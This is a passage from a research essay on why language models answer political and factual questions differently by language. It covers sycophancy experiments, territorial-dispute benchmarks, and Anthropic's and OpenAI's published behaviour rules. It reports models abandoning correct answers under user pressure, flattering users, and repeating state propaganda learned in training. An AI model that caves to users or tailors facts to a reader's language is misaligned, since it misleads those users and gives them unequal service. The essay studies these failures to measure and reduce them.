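Greece and Türkiye came close to war in 1996 over two uninhabited islets in the Aegean, which Greeks call Imia and Turks call Kardak. The dispute suits this test because most Greek speakers live in Greece and most Turkish speakers live in Türkiye. A dispute between Russia and Ukraine would suit it less well, because many Ukrainians speak Russian. A researcher could ask in Greek and in Turkish who owns the islets, and score the answers from 0 (Greece) to 10 (Türkiye). Some prompts would state no opinion, and in others the user would say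 that the islets belong to Greece or that they belong to Türkiye.

| Invented scores | No opinion | User says Greece | User says Türkiye |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy only: question in Greek | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Sycophancy only: question in Turkish | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Corpus only: question in Greek | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Corpus only: question in Turkish | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Both: question in Greek | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Both: question in Turkish | 7 | 5 | 8 |

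All three models have a gap of 4 points between Greek and Turkish when the user states no opinion. In the last model, changing the stated opinion moves the answer by 3 points in either language, so the model is clearly sycophantic. But stating an opinion shrinks the gap only from 4 points to 3.

share of the gap that disappears = (4 − 3) / 4 = 25 per cent

A model can therefore have a high rate of sycophancy even though sycophancy causes little of its language effect.

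This share is only a rough estimate of how much sycophancy contributes, partly because a stated opinion might weaken the effect of language even if sycophancy isn't the cause. That would make sycophancy look more important than it is. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* found a similar pattern when it gave 13 models American policy questions with a description of the user's political group, a stated opinion, both or neither. With both, the answers moved only about as far as the larger of the two separate shifts, and much less than their sum.

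The estimate of sycophancy could also be too low. When a user from a group called "Committed Conservatives" expressed a left-leaning opinion, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B still moved to the right, by 6.9 and 6.8 points on a scale from −10 to 10. Such a model might keep treating a Greek speaker as a typical Greek even after the speaker sided with Türkiye. The remaining gap between languages would then look like an effect of the training text. Having the user also name a country would help separate that effect from sycophancy.

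As in the tests of a stated country, the researcher should also include prompts that attribute the opinion to someone else, such as "My neighbour believes".

### The closest test on political facts

Few multilingual studies of sycophancy concern political facts. *Advancing Oversight Reasoning across Languages for Audit Sycophantic Behaviour via X-Agent* (Pucci and Ranaldi, 2025) describes the experiment closest to this design. Pucci and Ranaldi took 100 questions from BorderLines, the dataset of disputed territories, 50 in English and 50 in the claimants' languages. An answer was correct if it named the country that controls the territory. They then added a sentence in which the user said they believed the answer was a country that does not control it.

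| Correct answers | English, no opinion | English, wrong opinion | Other languages, no opinion | Other languages, wrong opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75% | 36% | 60% | 28% |
| Llama 3 8B | 60% | 24% | 52% | 18% |
| Llama 3 8B, reasoning version | 64% | 20% | 57% | 16% |
| Qwen3 8B | 64% | 19% | 59% | 17% |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning version | 60% | 19% | 55% | 17% |

These figures hardly support Pucci and Ranaldi's claim that sycophancy is substantially more pronounced outside English. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 39 percentage points in English and 32 in the other languages, and the other four models also lost slightly more in English. As a share of initially correct answers, the loss was slightly larger outside English (for GPT-4o, 53 per cent compared with 52). Either way, the difference is very small for a test with 50 questions in each group.

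The stated opinion was always wrong, but it did not always contradict what most speakers of the language believe. In the language of a country that claims a territory without controlling it, the wrong answer is that country's claim, which its people probably accept. In the controlling country's language, the same opinion would be unpopular. The published table combines these two cases. Reporting them separately would give a small version of the test in the previous section, using answers already collected.

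### Political opinions in six languages

In *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs*, Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad (2026) used 353 opinions from English tweets about abortion, climate change, feminism and atheism. They told three models that a friend held each opinion and asked the models for their own stance. The table shows how often the models agreed with the opinions.

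| Language | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 45% | 36% | 21% |
| Chinese | 18% | 43% | 8% |
| English | 18% | 11% | 3% |
| French | 18% | 43% | 12% |
| Portuguese | 10% | 2% | 6% |
| Spanish | 25% | 35% | 4% |

The language clearly made a difference, but the results don't show that sycophancy caused it. The opinion in the prompt was a friend's, and the models were never tested without an opinion in the prompt, so they may have had different views in each language. Aldahlawi and colleagues also found that the opinions a model agreed with only in Arabic were mostly against feminism or abortion. A sycophantic model would agree with the opposite opinions as well, so this one-sided agreement fits the corpus explanation better.

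The wording of the prompts may also have contributed. The one Spanish example the researchers print leaves out the question "What is your stance on this?", which appears in the other five languages.

### General knowledge and weak languages

When a user disputes an answer, a model may give up something it knew or replace one guess with another. In *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, Pokharel and Agrawal (2026) separated these cases by first checking whether the model answered correctly without pressure. They used 100 questions about common misconceptions and 100 on academic and professional subjects, in English, Spanish, French, Russian, Chinese and Japanese. The user then objected in one of four ways, such as by saying that most people disagreed.

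On the misconception questions, Qwen 2.5 7B abandoned 64 per cent of its correct answers in English but only 10 per cent in Japanese, although it was most accurate in English. For GPT-5.4 mini, the rate ranged from 16 per cent in Russian to 26 per cent in English. Llama 3.1 8B abandoned correct answers most often in Russian (53 per cent), so no language made every model more sycophantic. The user objected every time, so these rates include any answers that the models would also have changed after a neutral second question.

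When a model changed a wrong answer, the new answer was correct 40 to 45 per cent of the time. Counting every change as sycophancy would therefore have treated many corrections as failures.

Other studies found more sycophancy in languages other than English. Ranaldi and Pucci tested three open models in 11 languages, using questions that tended to provoke sycophancy, so the rates would probably be lower on ordinary questions. Llama 3 8B followed the user's hint on 44 per cent of general-knowledge questions in English and 59 per cent in the multilingual version of the same test. In Pucci and Ranaldi's earlier study, a wrong hint on mathematics problems lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 20 percentage points in English and 40 in Swahili. A user's answer may influence a model more when the model's own answer is less certain.

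*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) covers the most languages of these studies, but its results are the hardest to interpret. The researchers tested six open models in 38 languages on 33 topics, including political ideologies and immigration. For each prompt, they compared the probabilities the model assigned to two fixed replies, one that agreed with the user and one that didn't. Mistral 7B favoured the agreeing reply 28.0 per cent of the time in languages with plenty of training text and 57.2 per cent of the time in languages with almost none, such as Khmer and Lao. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 24.1 and 35.2 per cent.

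A model that understood neither reply would choose each about half the time, so weak ability alone could raise a low rate towards 50 per cent. Weak ability alone can't explain why several models exceeded 70 per cent on dangerous topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao, but a preference for the wording of the fixed replies might. The study didn't test prompts that expressed no opinion, which would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

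### Claude's manner in twenty languages

These experiments all use prompts that researchers wrote. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* reported how Claude behaved in 309,815 real conversations. The sample included roughly 5,000 conversations for each combination of three Claude models and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai. It covered only subjective tasks, such as advice about a new job.

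Anthropic grouped 3,307 values from an earlier study into 339. A Claude model then marked each value as present or absent in each conversation. Anthropic adjusted for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed, then looked for values that tended to appear together, which produced four axes.

| Axis | One end | Other end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Accommodating what the user wants | Guarding against risk and harm |
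| Warmth or rigour | Encouragement and positive framing | Accuracy and precision |
| Depth or brevity | Explaining in detail | Doing only what the user asked |
| Candour or execution | Admitting uncertainty | Giving a polished, confident answer |

Claude was most deferential in Arabic and most cautious in English. It was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, where it joked more and praised the user's ideas more often. It was most rigorous in English and Russian, where it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. Across languages, Claude varied more in how warm or rigorous it was than in how deferential or cautious it was, though deference is closer to sycophancy than warmth is.

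An answer can be warmer in one language than in another without making a different claim. Suppose two people ask, one in Hindi and one in Russian, about the same business plan, which underestimates the rent. The Hindi answer might praise the idea before mentioning the mistake, while the Russian answer starts with the mistake, but both users learn of it. The substance differs only if the Hindi answer leaves the mistake out or describes the rent estimate as realistic.

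The study can't show how often that happens, because it counted values and didn't compare claims. Deference can also mean respecting a user's preference for a short answer or a certain tone, which is different from agreeing with a false statement. To find out whether warmth affects substance, a researcher could submit the same flawed plan in every language and count how many answers point out the mistake.

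The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* reports that the four axes account for only about 15 per cent of the variation that remained after the adjustments. It also reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the models in the study, assigned the labels and might read ordinary Hindi politeness as warmth. Anthropic checked the labels on 800 conversations translated into eight languages but didn't rule out some remaining bias. The company also leaves open how much of the variation is desirable.

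### Whether sycophancy explains the language effect

Models often shift their answers towards opinions that users state. For this tendency to explain a language effect, models would also have to infer an opinion from the language alone and follow it. The experiment on American policy questions suggests this is possible, because all 13 models shifted their answers when the prompt described the user's political group but gave no opinion. The models that shifted most after a description tended to shift least after a stated opinion (a rank correlation of −0.76). A model could therefore do well on the usual tests of sycophancy and still follow opinions that it only infers.

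However, those descriptions came close to stating the user's opinions. One group was called "Faith and Flag Conservatives". Writing in Russian reveals much less about a user's opinions.

The evidence on language itself mostly suggests that sycophancy is not the main cause. The models in Chupilkin's audit leaned towards Ukraine even in Russian. Changing only the language of World Values Survey questions hardly moved models' answers towards the views of that language's speakers. Claude also challenges assumptions more readily in Russian, whereas flattery of Russian speakers would make it do so less readily.

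Sycophancy could still have a smaller effect. A model that gives a firm answer about the war might soften it for a Russian reader without reversing it. The effect could be larger on questions such as who owns the Aegean islets, to which several models seem to have no settled answer.

Sycophancy may also matter more in ordinary conversations than in audits, which usually try to keep opinions out of their questions. Someone in Moscow might ask in Russian why Ukraine staged the Bucha massacre, while someone in Kyiv asks in Ukrainian why Russian soldiers killed civilians there. A model that accepted both premises would give them contradictory accounts, even if it answered a neutral question correctly in both languages.

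## Deciding whether the difference is an alignment failure

An alignment failure is behaviour that departs from what a model ought to do by some stated standard. A difference between languages might count as a failure because one of the answers breaks the developer's published rules, because it misleads the reader, or because speakers of one language get worse answers than speakers of another. The same pair of answers can meet one of these standards and fail another, so anyone who calls a difference a failure should say which standard they are using.

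### What the developers have published

The October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, states that on objective questions the facts in an answer "should not differ based on how the user's question is phrased" (OpenAI, 2025). If the user adds an opinion, the model "should not change its stance solely to agree with the user".

Both sentences come from a passage on sycophancy, which mostly deals with hints about the answer a user would like, and neither mentions languages. Still, translating a question changes every word, and if a model shouldn't change the facts it states because of a leading adjective, it would be odd to let it change them because the question is in Russian.

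Other rules in the same edition apply more directly to contested facts. When a topic has several significant views, the model should give each attention in proportion to how widely accepted and well supported it is. When there is no valid opposing view, it should answer plainly and avoid "false neutrality". Avoiding a subject because it is controversial also breaks the rules. OpenAI's example is a question about Tiananmen Square, and one reply it marks as a violation describes the square's monuments and parades without mentioning 1989.

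OpenAI also allows answers to depend on local context. On moral questions, the model should generally describe laws, social norms and different cultural perspectives without taking a stance. It may also use what it knows about a user to interpret an ambiguous question. In one example, a user asks who is on the Giants' roster. The model may assume they mean the San Francisco baseball team if it remembers that they support it, but assuming this with no information about the user is a violation. The query language falls somewhere between these two cases because it is evidence about the user, but often unreliable.

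OpenAI announced a revised edition of the document in October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new edition is organised around five values, one of which is to be honest and transparent. Individual rules may have changed, but Mowshowitz (2026) compares the two editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and calls them "philosophically and practically similar". He quotes OpenAI's warning in the new edition against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". A model that assumed a reader wanted Moscow's account of Crimea because the question was in Cyrillic would be doing roughly that.

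These rules are partly aspirations. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the Spec "a target for where we want model behavior to go". Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, quotes OpenAI's admission that models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 2,360 prompts and found gaps between the models' behaviour and their developers' rules. The main analysis used each developer's own model as the judge, which seems more likely to hide faults than to exaggerate them. OpenAI's admissions don't excuse a language effect that breaks the rules, because the company has still missed its target.

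Anthropic's equivalent document is *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which covers most but not all of its models. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue, and a breach of character is harder to prove than a breach of a rule. In its July 2026 study of Claude in twenty languages, Anthropic acknowledges that the constitution names values such as honesty and warmth but doesn't specify how they should vary by language. It says it isn't "yet sure how much of this variation is desirable". Claude may be following each language's conversational norms, or its training may have worked better in some languages than in others. Anthropic adds that settling the question would mean weighing the views of those languages' speakers.

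That uncertainty doesn't apply to questions of fact. The study covered only subjective tasks, so it doesn't justify a model giving different accounts of the Bucha massacre in different languages.

Published rules can't be the only standard for deciding whether the difference is an alignment failure, because a developer may want its model to answer differently in different languages. If Yandex designed Alice to endorse Kremlin claims in Russian and refuse to answer the same questions in English, Alice behaved as Yandex intended.

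### Honesty and equal service

To judge whether an answer is honest, one can ask whether someone who read only that answer would come away with a false belief. OpenAI counts some omissions as lies, namely "deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth". Almost every answer leaves something out, so applying this standard depends largely on deciding which omissions are material.

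Under OpenAI's rule, only an explicit instruction can override the default of honesty. A user can therefore override it by writing "answer as the Russian foreign ministry would", but not simply by writing in Russian.

Two people who ask the same thing should get answers that are equally accurate, complete and frank, even if the wording differs. Checking this requires comparing their answers. In an example from OpenAI's Model Spec, the model marks the same proof of Pythagoras's theorem twice, once under the name Mike and once under the name Maria. Giving Mike 5 out of 5 and Maria 4.5 is a violation. Maria could not discover this from her own mark, just as a Hindi speaker can't discover from one conversation that Russian speakers get franker criticism. OpenAI's rule is about demographic details, but a small extension would cover language.

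A model can be honest and still serve people unequally. If it admits in Lao that it doesn't know something it explains well in English, it deceives no one, but Lao speakers get a less useful answer. Equal treatment doesn't guarantee honesty either, since a model could tell everyone the same lie.

### The case that it is a failure

The most distinctive complaint about language effects is that users can't see them. Levy Yeyati and colleagues apply the economist Albert Hirschman's idea that people discipline an organisation by leaving it or complaining. Users can do neither, because they "cannot switch away from, or protest, a difference they cannot see". They also say that most audits and public benchmarks use English, so companies have the strongest reason to correct faults in English. The researchers had no data on what companies spend in each language, so their claim about incentives is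 a hypothesis.

A defender could reply that newspapers also suit their readers, and few people would call a newspaper broken for that. Levy Yeyati and colleagues cite research in which the slant of newspapers followed their readers' preferences, while ownership explained little of it. But newspaper readers can usually see that rival papers exist and often know which way they lean, while a chatbot has the same name and apparent authority in every language. Anyone can now easily check for a difference by asking the chatbot to answer in another language and translating the result, but people will do this only if they already suspect one.

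The second complaint is that state messages reach users without their source. Someone who reads an article in *People's Daily* can see who published it and allow for that. A model that learns the article's claims in training may repeat them without attribution. The developer may not be able to trace them either, since Waight and colleagues found that most of the documents matching state media came from ordinary websites.

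This is an objection to propaganda, and it would apply equally if the model gave the same answer in every language. But the difference between languages makes the problem worse. In the 37-country comparison, local-language answers were most favourable to those in power, relative to English answers, in the countries with the least press freedom. So the people who would benefit most from an independent account were the least likely to get one in their own language.

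The simplest argument for calling the difference a failure is that facts, such as whether Russian soldiers killed civilians in Bucha, don't depend on who asks. But the meaning of a question can. "Who owns this island?" can mean who controls it or who has the better legal claim, and the usual meaning may vary by language. This explains some differences, but it doesn't justify leaving the reader to guess which question the model answered. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks about colleges in Rochester, and the model assumes Rochester, New York, and invites the user to correct it. A model could likewise state which sense of "owns" it used and invite correction.

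### The case that it need not be

Some differences are useful, such as the dialling code +82 in an answer to a question in Korean, or Popov's name in an answer about radio to a question in Russian. One way to judge a guess about the user is by what happens if it is wrong. A Kazakh who asks in Russian about radio loses nothing by reading about Popov. But a Ukrainian who asks in Russian about the war and is given Moscow's view gets a distorted account and may not realise why.

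Conversational norms also differ, so blunt criticism that sounds helpful in one language can sound contemptuous in another. A literal translation of the English reply might therefore convey a harsher judgement than the original. This is a good reason to change the tone but not to leave out the criticism, because being polite doesn't require hiding a mistake.

Moral disagreement between countries doesn't justify the differences in a model's answers across languages, because on the whole the differences don't follow that disagreement. If they did, a model might be right to express different values in different languages, since people in different countries disagree about divorce, authority and religion. But in the survey experiment by Wedgwood and colleagues, changing the language moved three of four models' answers slightly further from those of the people who speak it.

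It doesn't follow that everyone should get the values a model expresses in English. *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) compared Claude Sonnet's answers to 55 World Values Survey questions with data from 90 countries. Claude's answers were closest to those of northern European and English-speaking countries. When users described their cultural background, Claude changed its framing, but the effect on its substantive position was indistinguishable from zero for all twelve countries tested. Pourdavood warns that a constitution written within one culture may entrench that culture's biases.

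On most of the questions, Claude's answers also lay outside the range of national averages. They may be less extreme than this suggests, because a country's average combines people who disagree and so tends to lie towards the middle of the scale, whereas a model can give the same strong answer every time. If national averages on a ten-point scale run from 3 to 8, a model that always answers 9 is outside the range, even though millions of people would also answer 9. Still, a model that answered 9 in every language would be consistent but not neutral.

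On value questions, a model that follows OpenAI's rule explains the main positions and generally takes none, so it can avoid choosing between a different morality for each language and a single one for the world. But OpenAI also wants the model to say plainly that slavery and genocide are wrong, and someone has to decide which other questions to treat the same way.

The last argument for tolerating differences is that removing them might mean treating the English answer as correct. English answers are often better because English has the most text and the most auditors, but those auditors mostly catch errors that English speakers would notice. In the BBC test, some wrong answers to Hindi questions came from English pages. Forcing all languages to match English would spread such errors. Critics of language effects can accept all of this, because they want every answer to meet the same standard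 of evidence, which sometimes means changing the English answer.

### Wrong in every language

Consistency and accuracy are different properties, and the first is much easier to measure. Suppose that every question in a test has one right answer and that a model contradicts itself between two languages on a share *d* of the questions. Each contradiction contains at least one wrong answer, so

average accuracy across the two languages ≤ 1 − *d*/2

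A model that contradicts itself on 30 per cent of questions can be right at most 85 per cent of the time. But a model that never contradicts itself could have any accuracy from 0 to 100 per cent, so agreement proves very little about whether its answers are right.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, which favoured Beijing in both English and Chinese, is the clearest example so far of a consistent but biased model. A regulator who required only consistency would approve it and fault a model that was accurate in English but somewhat less accurate in Chinese. Yet the second model is clearly better for English speakers and may be better for Chinese speakers too.

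The formula also doesn't apply to questions with no single right answer, or to answers that differ only in what they mention, so counting every difference as an error would overstate the problem.

### Whether a failure has to be intended

Only some rules depend on the model's intention. OpenAI's definition of lying covers "intentionally untrue statements" and deliberate omissions. A model that has absorbed a false claim from Chinese newspapers may just be repeating what it learned, in which case it probably hasn't lied. But a model can accidentally break OpenAI's rule that facts should not vary with phrasing, because that rule doesn't require intent.

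A difference can be an alignment failure even if the developer meant well. *SpecEval* cites OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update. OpenAI meant the update as an improvement, but it made the model more sycophantic. Most people would call that an alignment failure even though nobody wanted it. Anthropic writes that Claude's values vary "in ways we didn't deliberately choose", which describes how the variation arose but leaves open whether it is acceptable.

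It is harder to decide whether a fault that comes from pretraining counts as an alignment failure. Some people would reserve "alignment" for what post-training is supposed to teach and call other faults ignorance. This view has some merit, because otherwise every wrong date in every small language would be an alignment failure and the term would mean little more than "error". But users can't tell at which stage a false claim entered the model, and the developer chose both the training text and when to release the model.

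A more useful test is whether the model can give the right answer when asked for it directly. Suppose a model repeats the Kremlin's account of Bucha in Russian. A researcher could then ask it, still in Russian, what international investigators found there. If it answers correctly, it had the knowledge and failed to use it, so ignorance is a poor explanation for its first answer. If it can't, the knowledge may never have transferred from English, as happened with the invented facts in the experiments by Gaber and colleagues.

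A model's lack of knowledge excuses only a failure to answer. OpenAI ranks a confident wrong answer below a hedged wrong one, and both below no answer. A model that has little information about a massacre when asked in Sango should therefore say so. If it confidently repeats a denial instead, the problem is at least partly overconfidence, which developers can address in post-training wherever the claim came from.

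Developers also can't assume that these differences will disappear as models become more capable. Levy Yeyati and colleagues describe a study of seven open models in fourteen languages, in which larger models' answers differed significantly between more pairs of languages. This may be because larger models answer more consistently within each language, which would make a gap of the same size easier to detect. Even so, the result doesn't support the idea that language effects occur only because models are weak.

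### A death toll

When an early ChatGPT model gave higher casualty figures in Arabic than in Hebrew, each figure could have come from a published estimate, so neither answer might have been dishonest. Both still broke OpenAI's published rules. OpenAI asks for approximate terms when a number is uncertain and suggests ranges where appropriate. In its example about extinct large animals, "100-150 species" is acceptable and "127 species" is a violation. The two answers also differed factually, which OpenAI's rule on phrasing forbids.

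By that standard, the difference is an alignment failure, although the experiment predates this edition of the rules. A model could avoid it by giving the same range in both languages and saying who made each estimate. It wouldn't matter if the Arabic answer named a Palestinian source first and the Hebrew answer an Israeli one. If investigators later established the true number, the range would have to narrow in both languages, and the case would become one of ordinary accuracy.

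### The status of Crimea

Several facts about Crimea are not in serious doubt. Russia has controlled the peninsula since 2014, and most governments regard it as Ukrainian. In March 2014, the United Nations General Assembly affirmed Ukraine's borders by 100 votes to 11, with 58 abstentions. Answering only "Russia" or only "Ukraine" leaves out either the legal position or who governs the people who live there.

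This case should be judged by honesty, because either omission would materially change what a reader understands. GPT-4's answer in Russian in 2023 was less misleading than a bare "Russia" because it mentioned Ukraine's international recognition. If a researcher's multiple-choice question allows only one country as an answer, the researcher is partly responsible for the omission, but the same one-word reply in an ordinary conversation would be an alignment failure.

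The wording can differ somewhat between languages. "Annexed" is the usual term in English, but its Russian equivalent sounds more like an accusation. In either language, a model could write that Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and claims it, while most states consider it part of Ukraine. It shouldn't give the two legal claims equal weight in Russian but not in Ukrainian. Under OpenAI's rule, attention should be in proportion to acceptance and evidence, neither of which changes with the language.

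### The inventor of the radio

Popov appeared much more often when the question was in Russian, but this is probably not an alignment failure. Both answers can be true, and the English answers almost always mentioned the dispute. Omitting Popov would be a lie only if his name would materially change the reader's understanding, which is hard to argue when the reader wants one paragraph on the history of radio.

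This case depends on the standard of equal service, which the model comes close to breaching. A student writing an essay in English on the invention of radio would be somewhat worse off if the answer left out Popov, a serious claimant. The model would fail the standard if users asked in both English and Russian for everyone with a claim to the invention, and only the Russian answer named him.

However, the insulin answers that credited one claimant and mentioned no rival are misleading in any language, so they would be a fault even if they were equally common in all twelve.

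### A warmer tone in Hindi

Claude praises people's ideas more in Hindi and challenges them more in Russian. Anthropic has not specified how warmth should vary, so the published rules don't settle whether this is a failure. Variation in warmth is not a fault in itself. Anthropic offers both Sonnet 4.6, which is relatively warm, and Opus 4.7, which criticises users' work more often. But people can read about that difference before choosing a model, whereas few would think of choosing a language to get a warmer or more critical response.

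The warmth would be a failure of honesty if it replaced substance. OpenAI's rules don't bind Claude, but one of their examples shows the distinction. A user asks for an opinion on a haiku that doesn't have the traditional number of syllables. An affectionate reply is acceptable if it mentions the syllables, but it violates the rules if it offers only affection. By the same test, praising the business plan in Hindi would be fine if the answer also said that the rent was underestimated.

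The difficult case is an answer that contains every criticism but still leaves a different impression. Anthropic suggests that two people who ask about the same business plan in Hindi and Russian might come away with different ideas of its quality. The relevant standard is equal service, which here means that both people should get the same impression of the plan, even if one answer contains more compliments. Hindi speakers may be used to polite praise and discount it, in which case the warmer Hindi answer could leave them with the same impression that Russian speakers get from the blunter one. They may also take the praise at face value and go ahead with the business. Researchers could find out by showing each version to native speakers of its language and asking how likely they think the business is to survive its first year. Until someone does, there isn't enough evidence to call the warmer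 tone a failure.

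## Reducing the difference and checking the result

A remedy works only if it acts on the cause of the difference. A better translation of the kimchi question will remove the difference if the ambiguous word *paocai* causes it, but not if DeepSeek learned opposite claims from Korean and Chinese text. If the cause is a rule the developer set, the developer has to change the rule. The table covers remedies for the other causes.

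| Remedy | Cause it could address | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Translate the question into English first | Text in each language, weak ability | General performance only |
| Retrieve sources in several languages | One-sided pages, text in each language | Territorial disputes |
| Tell the model to report other parties' views | Text in each language, inferred audience, sycophancy | Similar instructions only |
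| Filter or label state-coordinated text | State-coordinated text in pretraining | None found |
| Preference training for consistency | Text in each language, inferred audience | Undisputed facts, cultural questions |
| Steer the model's activations | Any cause that leaves a recognisable trace in them | Value statements |

### Translating the question into English

The system can translate each question into English, answer it, and translate the answer back without showing the user the extra steps. The model always answers an English question, so the original language can affect the answer only through translation.

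Translating a prompt into English often improves performance. Weeber and colleagues cite work by Etxaniz and colleagues in which multilingual models did better when they translated the prompt first. In *Improving Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Language Models through Dialectic Reasoning Argumentations*, Ranaldi, Ranaldi and colleagues (2025) had models use other languages instead of English to reason about retrieved documents. GPT-4o's accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell by 2.4 percentage points when it reasoned in German, 6.3 in Chinese and 8.6 in Arabic. There seems to be no published trial of how much translation reduces differences between languages on contested facts.

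Translating a question into English may deprive the model of useful information. Someone who asks in Korean for "our country's" dialling code needs +82, but the English version no longer indicates Korea. Facts that the model learned only in Hindi may also be harder to recall from an English question.

### Retrieving sources in several languages

If a chatbot reads only pages in the user's language, it may find only one side of a dispute. In *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested giving models passages in several languages instead. Their benchmark, BordIRlines, pairs 720 questions about the 251 BorderLines territories with Wikipedia passages in 49 languages. They gave each model ten passages per question and varied the languages of those passages.

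In the table, consistency is how often GPT-4o named the same country in two languages. Bias is how much more often it named the controlling country in that country's language than in its rivals' languages, as a percentage of the rate in the rivals' languages.

| Passages given to GPT-4o | Consistency | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7 | 14.3 |
| In the question's language | 76.9 | 12.4 |
| In English | 90.1 | 10.9 |
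| In English and all the claimants' languages | 85.2 | 2.4 |

Passages in the question's language made the answers less consistent, although the drop was smaller when averaged over ten runs (from 79.9 to 77.2). English passages gave the most consistent answers but left most of the bias in place. Passages from all sides removed nearly all of the bias, which makes them the better choice here despite the lower consistency. Accuracy in English also rose, from 77.0 per cent without passages to between 80.1 and 81.4 per cent with them.

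Passages from all sides don't help a model that can't use them properly, and they made some small models more biased. Bias rose from 3.5 to 40.9 for Command-R 7B and from 6.3 to 18.4 for Llama 3 1B.

Even GPT-4o sometimes gave different answers from the same passage when the language of the question changed. Given a neutral English text about the Spratly Islands, it said they belonged to Vietnam when asked in Vietnamese and to China when asked in simplified Chinese. Searching in several languages did little for people asking in English, because about 94 per cent of the passages it found for them were in English. A chatbot that searches the open web would probably find more propaganda than one that searches Wikipedia, which has rules about neutrality.

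Ranaldi and colleagues added a step in which the model quotes the relevant passages, discusses what each one supports, and writes a neutral summary before answering. They tested it on 20 BorderLines questions, each in English and two claimants' languages. GPT-4o's agreement with the controlling country across the three languages was 66.6 per cent without retrieval, 81.6 per cent with it, and 100 per cent with the extra step. For Llama 3 8B, the figures were 43.3, 51.6 and 68.3 per cent.

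Twenty questions are too few to show that the method works every time, and the score is based only on who controls the land. One question concerned the Sixty-Four Villages East of the River, an area that Russia took from China. With ordinary retrieval, GPT-4o's Chinese answer was that Russia controlled the area but that it legally belonged to China. With the extra step, the final answer was just "Russia". That counts as an improvement, but a reader would no longer learn that the claim exists. It would be better for answers in every language to state both who controls the area and who claims it.

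### Asking for the other side's view

Another approach, which needs no retraining, is to prompt the model to describe how each party sees the dispute. This should help if the model has learned both accounts but tends to give the one that is common in the user's language. If it has learned only one, it may make up the other.

No one seems to have tested exactly this instruction, and similar ones have had mixed results. In the original BorderLines study, Li and colleagues told GPT-4 to answer as a United Nations peacekeeper. Bias fell from 21.6 to 10.2, and the model assigned Crimea to Ukraine in both Russian and Ukrainian. But the peacekeeper instruction also created contradictions. GPT-4 had assigned the Golan Heights to Israel in both Hebrew and Arabic, but as a peacekeeper it switched to Syria in Arabic. For territories with no agreed controller, consistency fell from 65.6 to 56.3 per cent.

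Asking a model to be unbiased can also favour one side. In one experiment in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, models judged each country's account of an event separately, and the debiasing instruction worked against the Soviet Union's position.

Asking a model for specific content, such as each party's position, is probably safer than asking it to be neutral, because a developer can check whether that content appears in the answer. In the audit of inventions, answers were much less likely to omit all rivals when the question named two claimants, which suggests that models often leave out information they could provide. The instruction should also require the model to say what the evidence supports. Otherwise, an answer about Bucha could present the Kremlin's denial as one of two equally credible accounts.

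### Filtering or labelling state-coordinated text

If state-coordinated text in pretraining causes the difference, the developer could remove that text. Waight and colleagues found most of the matching documents outside government and news sites, so blocking those sites would miss most of it. A filter for copied wording would catch more, but it would also remove pages that quote an official statement to criticise it.

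Filtering out state media could make a model worse in small languages such as Uyghur, because it would leave even less text to learn from. The training data also needs to include what governments claim if the model is to report their positions.

The developer could also keep the articles and label them, adding a line to each that says who published or scripted it. The model might then learn to write "according to the Chinese government" instead of repeating the claim as fact. The Nature studies tested neither filtering nor labelling as a remedy. Researchers could fairly easily run a small trial of labelling by repeating the Llama 2 experiment with two sets of the same scripted articles, one with labels and one without.

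Neither method would remove a preference that the model acquires later. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven models before and after post-training by having them choose between countries in matched scenarios. In six of the seven, post-training shifted the choices towards the developer's country or region. They conclude that geopolitical bias comes from post-training, not pretraining. Their conclusion seems too broad, because the Llama 2 experiment showed that adding text can change a model's answers about China. But their result is a good reason to test a filtered model again after post-training.

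### Preference training in English alone

In direct preference optimisation, a form of post-training, the developer trains the model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, so that the preferred answer becomes more likely than the rejected one. Weeber and colleagues used this method to push two small models to the left or right. Each training set had 20,000 examples based on statements from English-language party manifestos.

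The models' answers then moved by almost the same amount in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. After training, Phi 3.5 showed no significant differences between the languages. Llama 3.1 8B showed one significant difference, on the welfare state, after training towards the right.

A developer may therefore be able to correct a political lean in these languages without collecting preferences in each one. However, a bias in the English examples would also spread to the other four languages. English training also may not reduce a difference between languages. If a model's German answers are two points to the left of its English ones and training moves both three points to the right, they are still two points apart.

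Answers in languages more distant from English may not change along with the English answers, because these languages share fewer word fragments and less political vocabulary with English, and many have less training text. Waight and colleagues retrained Llama 2 on scripted Chinese news and then post-trained it in English, but its Chinese answers were still more favourable to Beijing. English post-training may therefore leave much of what a model learned in Chinese intact.

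Weeber and colleagues cite a study in which English preference training reduced social bias in other languages, with no systematic difference between Western and non-Western languages. However, the effect of training may transfer more easily for social stereotypes than for claims about a border, on which texts in two languages directly contradict each other. The experiment needs repeating with Chinese, Arabic and Russian, and with contested facts.

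### Training for agreement between languages

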